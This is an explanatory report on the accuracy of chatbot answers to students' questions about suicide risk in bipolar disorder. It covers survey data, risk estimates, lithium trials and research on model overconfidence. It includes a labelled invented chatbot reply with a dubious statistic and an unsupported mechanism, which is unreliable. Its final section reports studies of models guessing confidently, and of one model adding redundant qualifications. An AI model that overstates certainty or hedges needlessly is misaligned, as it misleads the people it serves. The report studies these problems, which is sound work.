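# How safely chatbots answer students' questions about suicide risk and mental illness

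## What goes wrong when a student asks a chatbot about suicide risk?

Anyone who is thinking about suicide, or is worried about someone else, can call or text 988 at any hour in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland. Elsewhere, they can call the local emergency number or tell someone they trust.

General-purpose chatbots are conversational programs that run on large language models and are not designed specifically for mental health care. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Students use them for essays and revision, and many also ask them about their own troubles, so questions about suicide and mental illness come up in both uses. Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, are instead built to act as a friend or partner. Research on chatbots and suicide has concentrated on users in distress. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski,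 Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American text-message helpline Crisis Text Line, found that existing studies rely almost entirely on single-turn tests, in which a researcher sends one invented message and scores the one reply. Most of those messages imitate a person at risk and look quite different from a homework question.

### A constructed example

Suppose a student types, "Why do people with bipolar disorder have a high risk of suicide?" Bipolar disorder is a mental illness in which mood and energy shift in episodes that last days, weeks or months. During mania, a person may feel elated or irritable, sleep very little, talk and think fast, and take uncharacteristic risks. Hypomania is a milder and shorter form of mania. During depressive episodes, they may feel hopeless, slow and unable to enjoy anything. Many people are well for long periods between episodes, and treatment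 helps.

The reply below is an invented example. Its percentage and explanation are not safe to copy, because published estimates of the risk vary widely by group and period, and researchers have not settled the causes.

> Bipolar disorder carries a very high risk of suicide. Up to 20% of people with the condition die by suicide. This is because bipolar disorder lowers serotonin levels in the brain, which causes suicidal thoughts. If you or someone you know is affected, it is important to seek support.

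It reads well, and a tired student could paste it into an essay without a second look. It has three faults.

"Up to 20%" is a **risk figure without a date, a source or a time span**. An absolute risk is the share of a group to whom something happens over a stated time, and it is far smaller for a single year than for a lifetime. The sentence also leaves out which people the researchers counted. People admitted to hospital during a crisis are likely to be at higher risk than people who see a doctor now and then, so a percentage from the hospital group would overstate the danger for everyone else. Giving a relative risk, which is how many times more often something happens in one group than in another, would not be enough on its own. If one person in 10,000 in the general population died by suicide in a given year, a tenfold relative risk would mean ten in 10,000, or 0.1%, yet "ten times the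 risk" leaves a very different impression from "one in a thousand this year". A student writing an essay ends up with a wrong number, but a student who has the diagnosis, or whose mother has it, may read "20%" as a forecast.

The serotonin sentence states a cause as settled. It claims that one thing produces another by a named process, which is a stronger claim than calling something a risk factor. A risk factor is associated with a higher chance of an outcome, whether or not it causes it. The reply takes the observation that people with bipolar disorder die by suicide more often and explains it with a chain of chemical events, without saying that this explanation is in doubt. An examiner might mark it wrong, and a reader with the illness might conclude that the danger comes from their brain chemistry and that nothing they or anyone else does will change it.

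Another failure is telling a student to "seek support", which points to no human help. A referral, meaning any pointer to a crisis line, a counsellor or a trusted adult, has to name somebody if the student is to act on it. There is some evidence that students lack this information. *Unmet Need for Mental Health Services Among High School Students* (Kiplagat, Verlenden and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 2025 Youth Risk Behavior Survey, a questionnaire that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs in high schools every two years. It found that 15.4% of students had needed counselling or therapy in the past year and had not got it. The survey grouped their reasons into one option, which covered cost, not knowing how or where to get help, and anything else. A referral does not lower the cost of care, so nobody can tell from this option how many of those students a name and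 a number would have helped.

These faults could make each other worse for a reader at risk, because the reply gives a frightening number and a cause that sounds unchangeable but doesn't say where to get help.

### How a chatbot arrives at such a reply

A language model is a large mathematical function that a company has fitted to a huge body of text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Because the choice is random, the same question can get different answers. After this initial training, companies train the model further on example replies and on people's ratings of its output, which makes it more likely to produce replies that raters find clear and helpful. They also give it a system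 prompt, which contains standing instructions and comes before the user's first message.

This procedure helps explain the first two faults. An old percentage copied across hundreds of web pages can be a more likely continuation than a newer one that appears in a few journals. Its date and source get lost in the copying, and the calculation doesn't restore them. Popular articles also often finish a sentence that begins "this is because" with a short, confident cause. Many chatbots can now search the web and add what they find to the calculation, which lets them give a figure with its source and year. This helps only if the chatbot runs a search and finds a sound page.

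The model works from the system prompt, the conversation so far and, in some products, notes from earlier chats. In a new conversation without such notes, all it has about the student is a one-sentence question. A teacher who hears the bipolar question in class can see who is asking and may remember that the student has been missing lessons.

### Factual questions and disclosures

A factual question, such as the bipolar question, asks for information about suicide or mental illness and reveals nothing about the asker's own state. A disclosure reveals the user's own distress or suicidal thoughts, openly or indirectly. "I was diagnosed with bipolar last month and I don't see the point any more" is a disclosure, and a reply that answered it with statistics would fail to address the person's distress.

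Much of what young people type falls between those two. Shasta Scout's *‘I’m listening hard’*, a news report on Californian teenagers, describes Liliana Messinger, who began having panic attacks at the age of 10 and asked Apple's voice assistant questions she did not want to ask a person. One was "Why am I crying right now?" Like the bipolar question, it is phrased as a request for an explanation, but it also reveals distress. Messinger recalled knowing that something was wrong and not wanting to admit it to anyone. According to Zuromski and colleagues, chatbots perform worse when risk is indirect, ambiguous or revealed bit by bit, which is how adolescents tend to talk about it.

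The distinction therefore applies to messages, not to the people who send them. A student with a diagnosis, or one whose brother has just come out of hospital, may ask the bipolar question in exactly the same words as a classmate who only wants the marks. Even a chatbot that sorted messages perfectly would label all three as factual questions.

### Three settings

Where a student asks affects who could notice the exchange and who could add the missing referral. A pupil doing homework at home on a consumer chatbot gets whatever safeguards the company has chosen. The school is not involved, and parents see something of the exchange only if the product offers parental controls and they have switched them on.

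If a school supplies the chatbot, the school or its vendor may be able to write the system prompt so that replies name the school's own counsellor. Some products also let staff review conversations or receive an alert. In an English school, the alert would go to the safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for protecting pupils. The counsellor or safeguarding lead still needs time to see the student. California has roughly one school counsellor for every 432 students, Shasta Scout reports, while the recommended ratio is one for every 250.

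A university student with a personal account is usually a legal adult, so parental controls don't apply, and the university can't see the conversation. There may be a counselling service nearby, but the chatbot can't name it unless the student mentions the university or the chatbot looks the service up.

### Who asks

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *JAMA Pediatrics*, June 2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million people, had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those users, 42.8% sought it at least monthly. The figures come from a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people in November 2025. They cover young people seeking advice about their own feelings, and are the nearest measure available here because no survey in this report counts how many students ask chatbots factual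 questions about suicide.

The survey question covered advice or help "when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed", according to *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the announcement from RAND, the research organisation that ran the survey. It therefore included both a 13-year-old who once asked how to calm down before a test and someone who writes to a chatbot every night about wanting to die. RAND did not ask which chatbots people used or what they talked about.

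A year earlier the figure was 13.1%. The rise of six percentage points is probably too large to be chance, since a simple random sample of 1,009 has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, and weighting widens that only somewhat. The question's wording is a bigger worry. The summary of the earlier survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, describes a question about feeling "sad, angry, or nervous", with no mention of stress. If the question itself changed, and not just the way it was summarised, some of the increase may come from stressed students who would have answered no the first time. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026), a report from a health-care news outlet, also notes that RAND invited 1,727 people and 58.4% of them completed the survey. Those who did not may use chatbots more or less than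 those who did.

Use was more common among women and girls, among 18- to 21-year-olds, and among people who had spoken to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months. This last finding means that chatbot users include many young people who already have a reason for concern. The age difference also shows how easily relative figures are misreported. McBain and colleagues gave an odds ratio of 3.65 for the oldest group compared with 12- to 14-year-olds, which AJMC reported as "nearly 4 times as likely". Odds are the share who did something divided by the share who did not, so when a behaviour is common, an odds ratio overstates how many times as likely one group is to do it. If 10% of the youngest group had used chatbots this way, an odds ratio of 3.65 would put the oldest at about 29%, or roughly three times as many. Language models learn from texts that include news articles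 with errors like this.

Most of the users (63.3%) had told nobody about it. Friends were the most common confidants (28.0%), ahead of trusted adults such as parents, teachers and doctors (16.4%). Since 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 have taken a mental health question to a chatbot, about one in eight people in that age group has done so without telling anyone.

### A class of thirty

The Youth Risk Behavior Survey asks high-school students, "During the past 12 months, did you ever seriously consider attempting suicide?" In 2023 about one in five said yes, according to AJMC, which is equivalent to about six students in a class of 30.

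The number has since fallen. CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026) reports that fewer students had seriously considered suicide in 2025 than in 2023. An approximate share for 2025 follows from figures that Saelee, Beccia and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Binge Eating Behavior Among High School Students*, published for another purpose. In their data 27.1% of students who had seriously considered suicide reported binge eating on three or more days in the past month, against 15.3% of students who had not, and 17.2% of students overall. If *p* is the share who had considered suicide, then

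27.1*p* + 15.3(1 − *p*) = 17.2,

which gives *p* = 1.9 ÷ 11.8, or about 16%. That is a back-calculation from rounded numbers, and it covers only the students who answered the question about eating. It comes to about five in a class of 30.

Other surveys give similar or lower figures. *A composite measure of healthy lifestyle and the association with suicidal behaviors*, a study of young people in China, cites a rate of 16.5% for suicidal ideation (thinking about or considering suicide) among 12- to 15-year-olds in 83 countries, which is again about five in a class of 30. The lowest estimate comes from the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which found serious thoughts of suicide in 10% of 12- to 17-year-olds in 2024, or three in the class, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. That survey includes younger children and reaches people through their households, where a teenager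 may be less frank than on a school questionnaire.

Even at the lowest figure, 10%, a class of 30 very likely includes at least one student who seriously considered suicide in the past year. If students were independent of one another, the probability would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. At 16% it is above 99%. Having had such thoughts in the past year does not necessarily mean a student is in danger today, and most people who have them do not go on to die by suicide. But a teacher who sets the bipolar question as homework for the whole class can expect that several of the students who type it into a chatbot have thought about suicide.

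When a student asks about suicide risk unprompted, it is harder to judge how likely that student is to be at risk. The student may ask out of private worry, which would make risk more likely, or out of a general interest in psychology. A chatbot cannot tell which from the question alone. Most young people who take their troubles to a chatbot have told nobody else, so there may be no adult who knows to ask the student about it.

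## How high is the suicide risk in bipolar disorder, and what is known about its causes?

People with bipolar disorder die by suicide more often than other people, and a chatbot that tells a student so is right. It is harder to say how much more often. The "up to 20%" in the constructed reply resembles a figure in *Molecular Changes Associated with Suicide* (2023), a scientific review by Navarro, Marín-Mayor and colleagues. In one paragraph, the review states that the risk of suicide in bipolar disorder is about 60 times that of the general population, that patients die by suicide 20 to 30 times as often as their peers, and that 10–20% of patients die this way. A student could cite this journal article for any of the three claims but could not tell which study supports it, because a single block of references follows them all.

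### Why the published figures differ

"10–20%" is an absolute risk, while the multiples are relative risks. A common relative risk is the standardised mortality ratio, which is the number of deaths among patients divided by the number expected if they had died at the same rate as the general population. A relative risk depends on which patients the researchers chose, how long they followed them, and whom they compared them with.

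*All-cause and cause-specific mortality among people with bipolar disorder* (Biazus, Beraldi and colleagues, 2023) pooled 57 samples from 16 countries, and 25 of those samples had figures for suicide. *Risk profiles before suicide mortality in patients with bipolar disorder* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) followed people who had been admitted to hospital in Taiwan. *Absolute risk of suicide after first hospital contact in mental disorder* (Nordentoft, Mortensen and Pedersen, 2011) used national registers to follow Danes from their first contact with specialist mental health services. In *Prevention of suicidal behavior with lithium treatment*, Tondo and Baldessarini (2024) cite their earlier meta-analysis of 28 studies.

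| Source | Patients with bipolar disorder | Follow-up | Deaths by suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biazus and colleagues | About 180,000, from hospitals and the community | Varied by study | 11.69 times as many as in the comparison groups |
| Lin and colleagues | 45,211 hospital inpatients | 2001 to 2021 | 20.9 times as many as expected (47.0 under age 30, 9.5 over 60) |
| Nordentoft and colleagues | Danes born from 1955 to 1991 | Up to 36 years | 7.77% of men, 4.78% of women |
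| Tondo and Baldessarini | 21,484, pooled from 28 studies | 9.93 years on average | 0.39% a year |

The 95% confidence interval of 9.22 to 14.81 shows how precisely Biazus and colleagues could estimate the average ratio of 11.69. To show how much the ratio varies between studies, they also calculated a prediction interval of 3.71 to 36.90, the range in which the true ratio in a new study of the same kind should fall 95% of the time. That range includes "20 to 30 times", but "60 times" is well above it. They found no clear reason for the variation. Age was an obvious possible explanation, but too few studies reported their patients' average age for them to test it.

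The Taiwanese figures suggest that age matters a great deal, although a ratio of 47.0 does not mean that young patients die by suicide five times as often as patients over 60. Few young people in the general population die by suicide, so the same number of deaths among young patients produces a larger ratio. The annual rates that Lin and colleagues give run from about 85 per 100,000 patients over 60 to about 265 per 100,000 in the age group with the highest rate. That is a threefold difference at most, while the ratios differ fivefold. (The paper prints six rates for five age groups, so it is unclear which one belongs to the under-30s.)

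Hospital samples also raise the estimates. Tidemalm, Haglund and colleagues (2014) argue in *Attempted Suicide in Bipolar Disorder* that researchers have probably often overestimated the risk for this reason. Tondo and Baldessarini describe a sample of 843 outpatients in Sardinia in which 0.15% died by suicide each year, less than half the two researchers' pooled rate. Biazus and colleagues found no difference between inpatient and community samples, but their published results for that comparison cover deaths from all causes. Most of those deaths are not suicides, so the comparison could easily miss a difference in suicide alone.

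Relative risk also depends on the comparison group. Nordentoft and colleagues compared patients with people who had no psychiatric contact, of whom 0.72% of men and 0.26% of women died by suicide. Dividing the patients' figures by these gives a relative risk of about 11 for men and 18 for women. Men with bipolar disorder had the higher absolute risk, but women had the higher relative risk because so few women in the comparison group died by suicide. A chatbot could truthfully tell one student that men with the illness are at greater risk and another that women are, but both would be misinformed unless it said whether it meant absolute or relative risk.

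### From a yearly rate to a lifetime

The yearly rate in the table is the number of suicides divided by the total years of follow-up. The 21,484 people were followed for an average of 9.93 years each, or about 213,300 years in total, and 823 of them died by suicide. Dividing 823 by 213,300 gives 0.0039, or 0.39% a year, which is about one suicide a year for every 259 patients. Tondo and Baldessarini describe this as the rate without lithium, a drug that many people with bipolar disorder take, so it may be somewhat too high for patients as a whole.

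They compare it with an international rate of about 0.015% a year, or 15 per 100,000 people, which gives a ratio of 26 and is one way to arrive at "20 to 30 times". But the general-population rate is uncertain. Navarro and colleagues put suicides worldwide at more than 700,000 a year, which is about 9 per 100,000 in a population of nearly eight billion. With that rate, the same 823 deaths would give a ratio of about 43. Neither comparison is ideal, since a fair one would use people of the same age and sex in the countries where the patients lived.

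The calculation also helps explain how the older lifetime figures could arise. If 0.39% of the surviving patients died by suicide every year for 36 years, the total would be about 13%, within the "10–20%" range. The Danish registers, which covered up to 36 years, gave 5% for women and 8% for men. One reason for the gap is that, as Lin and colleagues note, the risk is higher in the first few years of the illness, so applying a rate from those years to a whole lifetime overstates the total. The Danish patients also included people who had never been admitted to hospital. Nordentoft and colleagues point out that earlier lifetime estimates came from selected samples with incomplete follow-up, and that their own are lower than those most often cited. They found a figure of 17% only for men with bipolar disorder who had also harmed themselves.

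Papers can misreport even reliable figures from other studies. In *Effects of lithium on suicide and suicidal behaviour*, Nabi, Stansfeld and colleagues (2022) cite the Danish study as showing that around 3% of people hospitalised with bipolar disorder later die by suicide. They may have used the share who had died by suicide when the study ended, although many patients had been followed for far less than 36 years.

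The Danish result is probably the best single figure for a school essay, provided the student includes its details. About 8% of men and 5% of women with bipolar disorder in Denmark died by suicide within 36 years of their first contact with mental health services, compared with fewer than 1% of people with no psychiatric contact. More than nine in ten of those with the disorder did not die by suicide. A student who has the diagnosis should know that these patients first sought help between about 1970 and 2006, and that an average over thousands of people does not predict what will happen to any one of them.

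### Why a risk factor is not a mechanism

A student who asks "why" wants to know the cause, but most of the research identifies risk factors. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), a meta-analysis by Franklin and colleagues, found that these factors predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance. It combined 3,428 estimates from 365 studies, spanning 50 years of research, that measured possible risk factors first and recorded the outcomes later. No category of risk factor predicted the outcomes much better than the others, and prediction had not improved over the 50 years.

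Risk factors may still be real despite this finding. Most of the studies tested one factor at a time, and Franklin and colleagues cautioned that they could judge only the narrow kind of research that existed. They recommended algorithms that combine many factors. Nine years later, in *Effect of psychotropic medications on suicide-related outcomes*, Kozhevnikova, Emilian and colleagues (2026) were still calling for researchers to develop and validate such models.

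Among Swedish women with bipolar disorder, a recent mood episode was strongly associated with suicide attempts but predicted them poorly. Tidemalm and colleagues followed 6,086 patients with bipolar disorder for an average of 2.4 years. Of the 2,359 women who had had a mood episode in the year before the study, 229 (9.7%) attempted suicide, compared with 24 (1.8%) of the 1,319 women who had not. Nine in ten of the women who attempted suicide had therefore had a recent episode. But so had nearly two thirds of all the women, and 90% of those with a recent episode made no attempt.

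A factor can also predict suicide attempts without causing them. In the same study, men who had been psychiatric inpatients in the previous year had 3.57 times the odds of a suicide attempt, and women 2.68 times. Severe illness probably leads to both admission and attempts, and few people would conclude that hospital care causes the attempts. The same error is harder to spot with impulsivity or a brain chemical, because those sound like causes. To show that something is a mechanism, researchers need evidence that it comes before the outcome and that changing it changes the outcome, and ideally an account of the steps in between.

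### How well the evidence supports the usual explanations

Among the possible causes, depressive episodes have the best support, so an accurate answer would begin with them. Lin and colleagues matched each of 1,370 patients who died by suicide with ten living patients of the same sex and about the same age. In every age group, doctors had recorded depressive episodes in the preceding three months more often among those who died. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because those patients had also seen psychiatrists more often, which gave doctors more chances to record a diagnosis. But two other studies also found a link with depressive episodes. Tidemalm and colleagues found about twice the odds of a suicide attempt among people who had had four or more depressive episodes in their lives, and no increase among those with many manic ones. A later Swedish study by Hansson and colleagues,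 described on the research-summary website National Elf Service, linked recent depressive episodes to deaths as well as attempts, though it included only 90 deaths among 12,850 patients.

The evidence linking mixed episodes, in which depressive and manic symptoms occur together, to suicide risk is weaker. In the Swedish cohort, women with a history of many mixed episodes had 1.40 times the odds of an attempt, with a confidence interval that only just excluded no effect. The result for men was not significant. Macellaro, Cafaro and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed States and Suicidality in Bipolar Disorder*, assessed 903 outpatients over 14,213 visits. Depressive symptoms were associated with suicidal thoughts or behaviour both in mixed depression and in mania or hypomania. Manic symptoms were associated with them only in mania or hypomania, and gave no protection in mixed episodes. The question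 about suicide came from the same scale that measured depression, which may explain some of the association with depressive symptoms.

Alcohol and drug problems are a fairly consistent risk factor, though the link varies by group. They predicted suicide attempts among Swedish men but not women. In Taiwan, mental disorders due to alcohol or drugs were associated with suicide most clearly among patients under 30. Drinking could deepen depression or weaken restraint, or people might drink more because they are already in despair. The register studies cannot separate these possibilities.

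The Swedish data support telling a student that people who have been inpatients in the past year are at higher risk of suicide. The data do not record how many days had passed since discharge, so they cannot show whether the risk is especially high in the first weeks, as some accounts suggest. They also do not show that discharge itself causes the higher risk.

Impulsivity is often used to explain suicide risk in bipolar disorder, but most of the many studies of it are not designed to establish a cause. Dempsey, Dodd and colleagues (2024), in *The Types of Psychosocial Factors Associated with Suicidality Outcomes*, reviewed 164 studies of psychological and social factors in bipolar disorder. Forty looked at impulsivity, and 33 of those used versions of one self-report questionnaire. Of the 164 studies, 143 were cross-sectional, meaning they measured everything at one time, and only 18 followed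 people over time. If people who have attempted suicide describe themselves as impulsive, the trait may have contributed to the attempt, or the attempt may have changed how they see themselves. The 66 studies of childhood trauma and stressful events raise a similar problem with memory, although childhood abuse does come before an adult's suicide attempt.

The constructed reply's sentence about serotonin has some research behind it, but nobody has established the mechanism it describes ("lowers serotonin levels, which causes suicidal thoughts"). Serotonin is one of the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Tondo and Baldessarini list several findings of reduced serotonin activity in the brains of people who died by suicide, and low levels of a serotonin breakdown product in the spinal fluid of some people who had attempted it. These measurements were made after the death or attempt,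 and the circumstances of a death can alter brain tissue. If low serotonin activity caused suicide, antidepressants that increase it should prevent suicide, but Tondo and Baldessarini see no clear sign that such drugs do. They suspect that several chemical systems are involved. It would be defensible to tell a student that changes in serotonin may play a part.

Research on stress hormones is at a similar stage. Navarro and colleagues report that patients with suicidal thoughts or behaviour tend to have more cortisol in their saliva at bedtime and higher levels of the hormone that starts the body's stress response. Fear and sleeplessness can raise cortisol, so the extra cortisol may be a result of the crisis rather than its cause.

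The evidence that inheritance matters is stronger than the evidence for any particular gene. Identical twins resemble each other in suicidal behaviour more than non-identical twins do, which suggests some genetic influence, though this evidence concerns suicidal behaviour in general, not only in people with bipolar disorder. Searches across the genome in people with bipolar disorder have found a few candidate locations, but there is no accepted explanation of what they do. In the Swedish cohort, having a parent, sibling or child with a mood disorder did not predict suicide attempts, at least among the 3,348 patients for whom the register held that information. This research does not show that a student with bipolar disorder in the family has inherited a tendency towards suicide.

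### Does lithium lower the risk?

A treatment that lowered the suicide rate would come closer to showing a cause than any of these associations, and it would matter more to patients. The main candidate is lithium, which doctors prescribe as a salt to steady mood. Researchers have argued for decades about whether it lowers the suicide rate, and a chatbot can find confident statements on both sides.

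Early evidence suggesting that lithium lowers suicide risk came from studies that compared patients who took it with patients who did not, or the same patients on and off the drug. In 2006 Baldessarini, Tondo and others pooled 31 studies, most of them not randomised, and found about a fifth as many suicides and attempts with lithium as without it. The difference is smaller in stricter studies. Tondo and Baldessarini report that suicidal acts were almost four times as common without lithium in open studies, where everyone knew who was taking it. In six randomised, placebo-controlled trials they were 1.91 times as common without lithium, a difference that was not statistically significant.

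The most influential result on suicide deaths alone came from Cipriani and colleagues in 2013. In four trials with 485 people, six people on placebo died by suicide and none on lithium did. Half of those deaths came from a single German trial. Nabi and colleagues point out that doctors in that trial could learn who was taking lithium if they suspected a patient was at risk or was not taking the tablets. Patients on lithium may then have received closer attention, which could have protected them.

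The largest trial of whether lithium prevents suicidal behaviour enrolled 519 US veterans with depression or bipolar disorder. Its investigators stopped it early because suicide-related events were about equally common on lithium and placebo, and continuing was unlikely to show a benefit. Tondo and Baldessarini call the trial inconclusive, objecting that patients had less lithium in their blood than is usual in practice, that treatment was short, that the trial excluded people with several earlier suicide attempts, and that it mixed too many diagnoses. If lithium works mainly in people with bipolar disorder who take a full dose for years, this trial could have missed the benefit. It is still evidence against lithium quickly preventing suicidal behaviour in a broad group of patients.

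Nabi and colleagues then pooled 12 trials published since 2000, with 2,578 people. Two of the 1,278 people on lithium died by suicide, compared with five of the 1,300 on placebo or usual treatment. The odds ratio was 0.41, but the confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 2.49, so the data were compatible with almost complete protection and with more than double the risk. If lithium made no difference, each of the seven deaths would be about equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur about 45% of the time. Suicide attempts give a steadier comparison because they are more frequent, and they showed no benefit, with rates of 4.3% on lithium and 3.7% in the comparison groups.

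Bschor, Adli and colleagues (2022), 18 researchers who regard lithium's protective effect as well established, replied in *Letter of response to Nabi*. They objected that the review had left out 15 trials from before 2000 and all trials that compared lithium with another drug. They also disputed how it had counted deaths in the veterans' trial, in which three people on placebo had died and Nabi and colleagues had counted one as a suicide. Counting all three, they wrote, made the result statistically significant.

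The reviewers defended their choices in *Evidence does not confirm that lithium prevents suicide* (2022), by Moncrieff, Plöderl and colleagues. One of the two extra deaths was a suicide a month after the trial had ended, and the investigators had not classed the other as a suicide. The reviewers had left out older trials because those often failed to report deaths, and an analysis that included them had still found no significant difference. They said that whether lithium works better than other drugs is a different question from whether it works.

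Their handling of the deaths is consistent, since other trials may also have missed suicides that happened after they ended. The significant result also depends on the statistical method. If each death were a coin toss between the two groups, nine deaths would split seven to two or more unevenly about 18% of the time, which is far from significant. That same autumn, Riblet, Shiner and colleagues (2022) reported in *Lithium in the prevention of suicide in adults* that the odds of suicide across seven trials were 70% lower on lithium, just short of significance. The result became significant when they added the one death that the veterans' trial had not classed as suicide.

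The argument continued in 2024, when the psychiatrist Nassir Ghaemi reanalysed the data without the trials in which nobody had died, because he thought they had probably excluded suicidal patients. In *Uncertainty about lithium and suicide*, Moncrieff, Stansfeld and colleagues (2025) replied that some trials in which people had died also excluded such patients, and that a finding that depends on how one or two deaths are classified is not strong support. Another meta-analysis, by Wang and colleagues, found a non-significant reduction in suicides and attempts across 15 studies, according to the review *Pharmacological Management, Safety, and Outcomes in Bipolar Disorder*.

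More meta-analyses of the same trials are unlikely to settle whether lithium prevents suicide, because the trials are too small. If 0.39% of untreated patients die by suicide in a year and lithium halves that rate, the standard formula gives a sample size of about 12,000 people per group for a one-year trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nabi and colleagues had about 1,300 per group.

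Data from health records favour lithium. Kozhevnikova and colleagues pooled observational studies and found that people with bipolar disorder who took lithium had 62% lower odds of dying by suicide. They also found signs that studies favourable to lithium were more likely to be published, and they state that their findings are not causal. People who keep taking a drug that requires regular blood tests may differ from those who do not. Nylander, Lexne and colleagues (2026), in *Bipolar Disorder VI*, followed 192 patients for about 25 years and found that those who had attempted suicide had taken lithium less reliably and responded to it less well. Differences like these would make lithium look protective even if it had no effect on suicide.

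Comparing people with themselves removes some of this bias, because a person's genes and childhood are the same on and off the drug. *Anti-Suicidal Effects of Lithium, Ketamine, and Clozapine* reports a Swedish study of 51,535 patients that used this method and found 14% fewer suicide-related events during periods on lithium. That effect is much smaller than 62%, but most of the events such a study counts are not deaths, and people may stop taking the drug just when they are becoming ill. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trials have not confirmed one.

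Both sides agree that suicidal acts become more common after people stop taking lithium. Tondo and Baldessarini found that in one group of 360 patients, the increase was greatest in the first months and about twice as large when people stopped within two weeks as when they stopped gradually. Anyone taking lithium who reads that its benefits are in doubt should talk to their prescriber before changing anything.

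## Do chatbots explain mental illness with more certainty than the evidence allows?

No published study appears to have checked chatbot replies for claims about the mechanisms behind suicide, so nobody knows how often students receive claims like the one about serotonin in the constructed reply. The indirect evidence comes from research on how language models come to sound certain, and from tests on other health topics. Most of it suggests that overconfident explanations are common, although some of the newest models hedge more than they need to.

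### Old figures and simple causes in the training text

Text that has built up over decades tends to mention old findings more often than new ones. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched an openly published collection of training text for the titles of Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question and are updated as new studies appear. Older reviews came up more often. The researchers also asked eight models 512 questions on which a later review had changed the verdict, for instance from "not enough information" to "supported". The models gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time. There were only three possible verdicts, so a model answering at random would have given the outdated one about a third of the time, which makes this weaker evidence than it looks.

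In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines that professional bodies had revised. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible answers that matched neither, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% and one of the other two wrong answers 3%. When it chose a wrong answer, it chose the outdated one about five times in six, compared with one in three if it had picked among the wrong answers at random.

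The models also did steadily worse on more recent guidelines. Scores did not drop suddenly at the date a model's training text ended, and Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in that text. With search tools, results ranged from 3% worse to 14% better, so connecting a chatbot to a search engine may not fix the problem. Neither test included suicide figures, but the older "10–20%" estimate could persist in the same way.

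Exact figures that come from a single paper are another difficulty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) analyses facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It shows mathematically that, after initial training, a model's error rate on such facts should be expected to be at least as high as the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The 7.77% figure for Danish men is like a birthday in that a model could not work it out from the rest of the text.

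Simple explanations of mental illness can spread for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In *Where do “chemical imbalance” beliefs come from?*, Schroder, Tovey and colleagues (2025) charted how often the phrase "chemical imbalance" appeared in Google's collection of digitised books from 1920 to 2019. The phrase became popular after drug companies introduced Prozac and similar antidepressants in the 1980s and advertised depression as an imbalance that the drugs could correct. Textbooks adopted the explanation too. A scientific article had set out an early and fairly cautious version of the idea in 1965, but the phrase did not become popular then.

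The training text also contains many rebuttals of the chemical imbalance theory. A widely reported 2022 review by the psychiatrist Joanna Moncrieff and colleagues found no reliable link between depression and serotonin. A chatbot asked directly whether depression is a chemical imbalance may well answer that it is not. The bipolar question doesn't mention the theory, so it is less likely to prompt a rebuttal.

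Models are also poor at telling whether one statement explains another. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) tested this and found that models were more likely to accept an explanation when the two statements shared vocabulary, whether or not the explanation was valid. Larger models recognised more of the valid explanations but were more easily misled by shared words. Articles about suicide and articles about serotonin share many words, so models could be too ready to accept a causal link between the two.

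### What tuning rewards

When companies tune a chatbot on people's ratings, they often use a reward model, a second model trained on those ratings to score new replies in the raters' place. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident answers, the chatbot will learn to answer more confidently.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five publicly available reward models for a bias against hedged answers. They took answers to questions in mathematics and general knowledge and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some of them. A wrong answer with that warning is less harmful than the same answer without it, so it should score higher, but all five models tended to score it lower. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it out fell by 22.6% on average. Companies keep their own reward models private, so outsiders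 can't check whether ChatGPT or Gemini was tuned with the same bias.

Length affected the scores less consistently than confidence did. The oldest of the five reward models gave long answers higher scores, while several newer ones gave them lower scores. There is therefore better evidence that tuning favours confident answers than that it favours complete ones.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that the bias arises because human raters mark down replies that admit uncertainty or give little information. Such ratings would also help explain why GPT-4o mostly wrote that "studies have shown" an effect without naming the studies, a pattern that Vladika and colleagues noticed and attributed to preference tuning.

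Developers also compare models on standard tests, and Kalai and colleagues argue that most of these tests encourage guessing. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and "I don't know" would score higher.

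Some recent models have moved in the opposite direction, towards too much hedging. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra, the newest OpenAI model they tested, added 1.3 unsupported qualifications per 100 words to paragraphs that analysed results, compared with 0.04 in the original paragraphs. Two PhD students checked a sample against the full papers and judged most of the added qualifications redundant. But when GPT-6-astra removed a claim altogether, that claim had usually been overstated.

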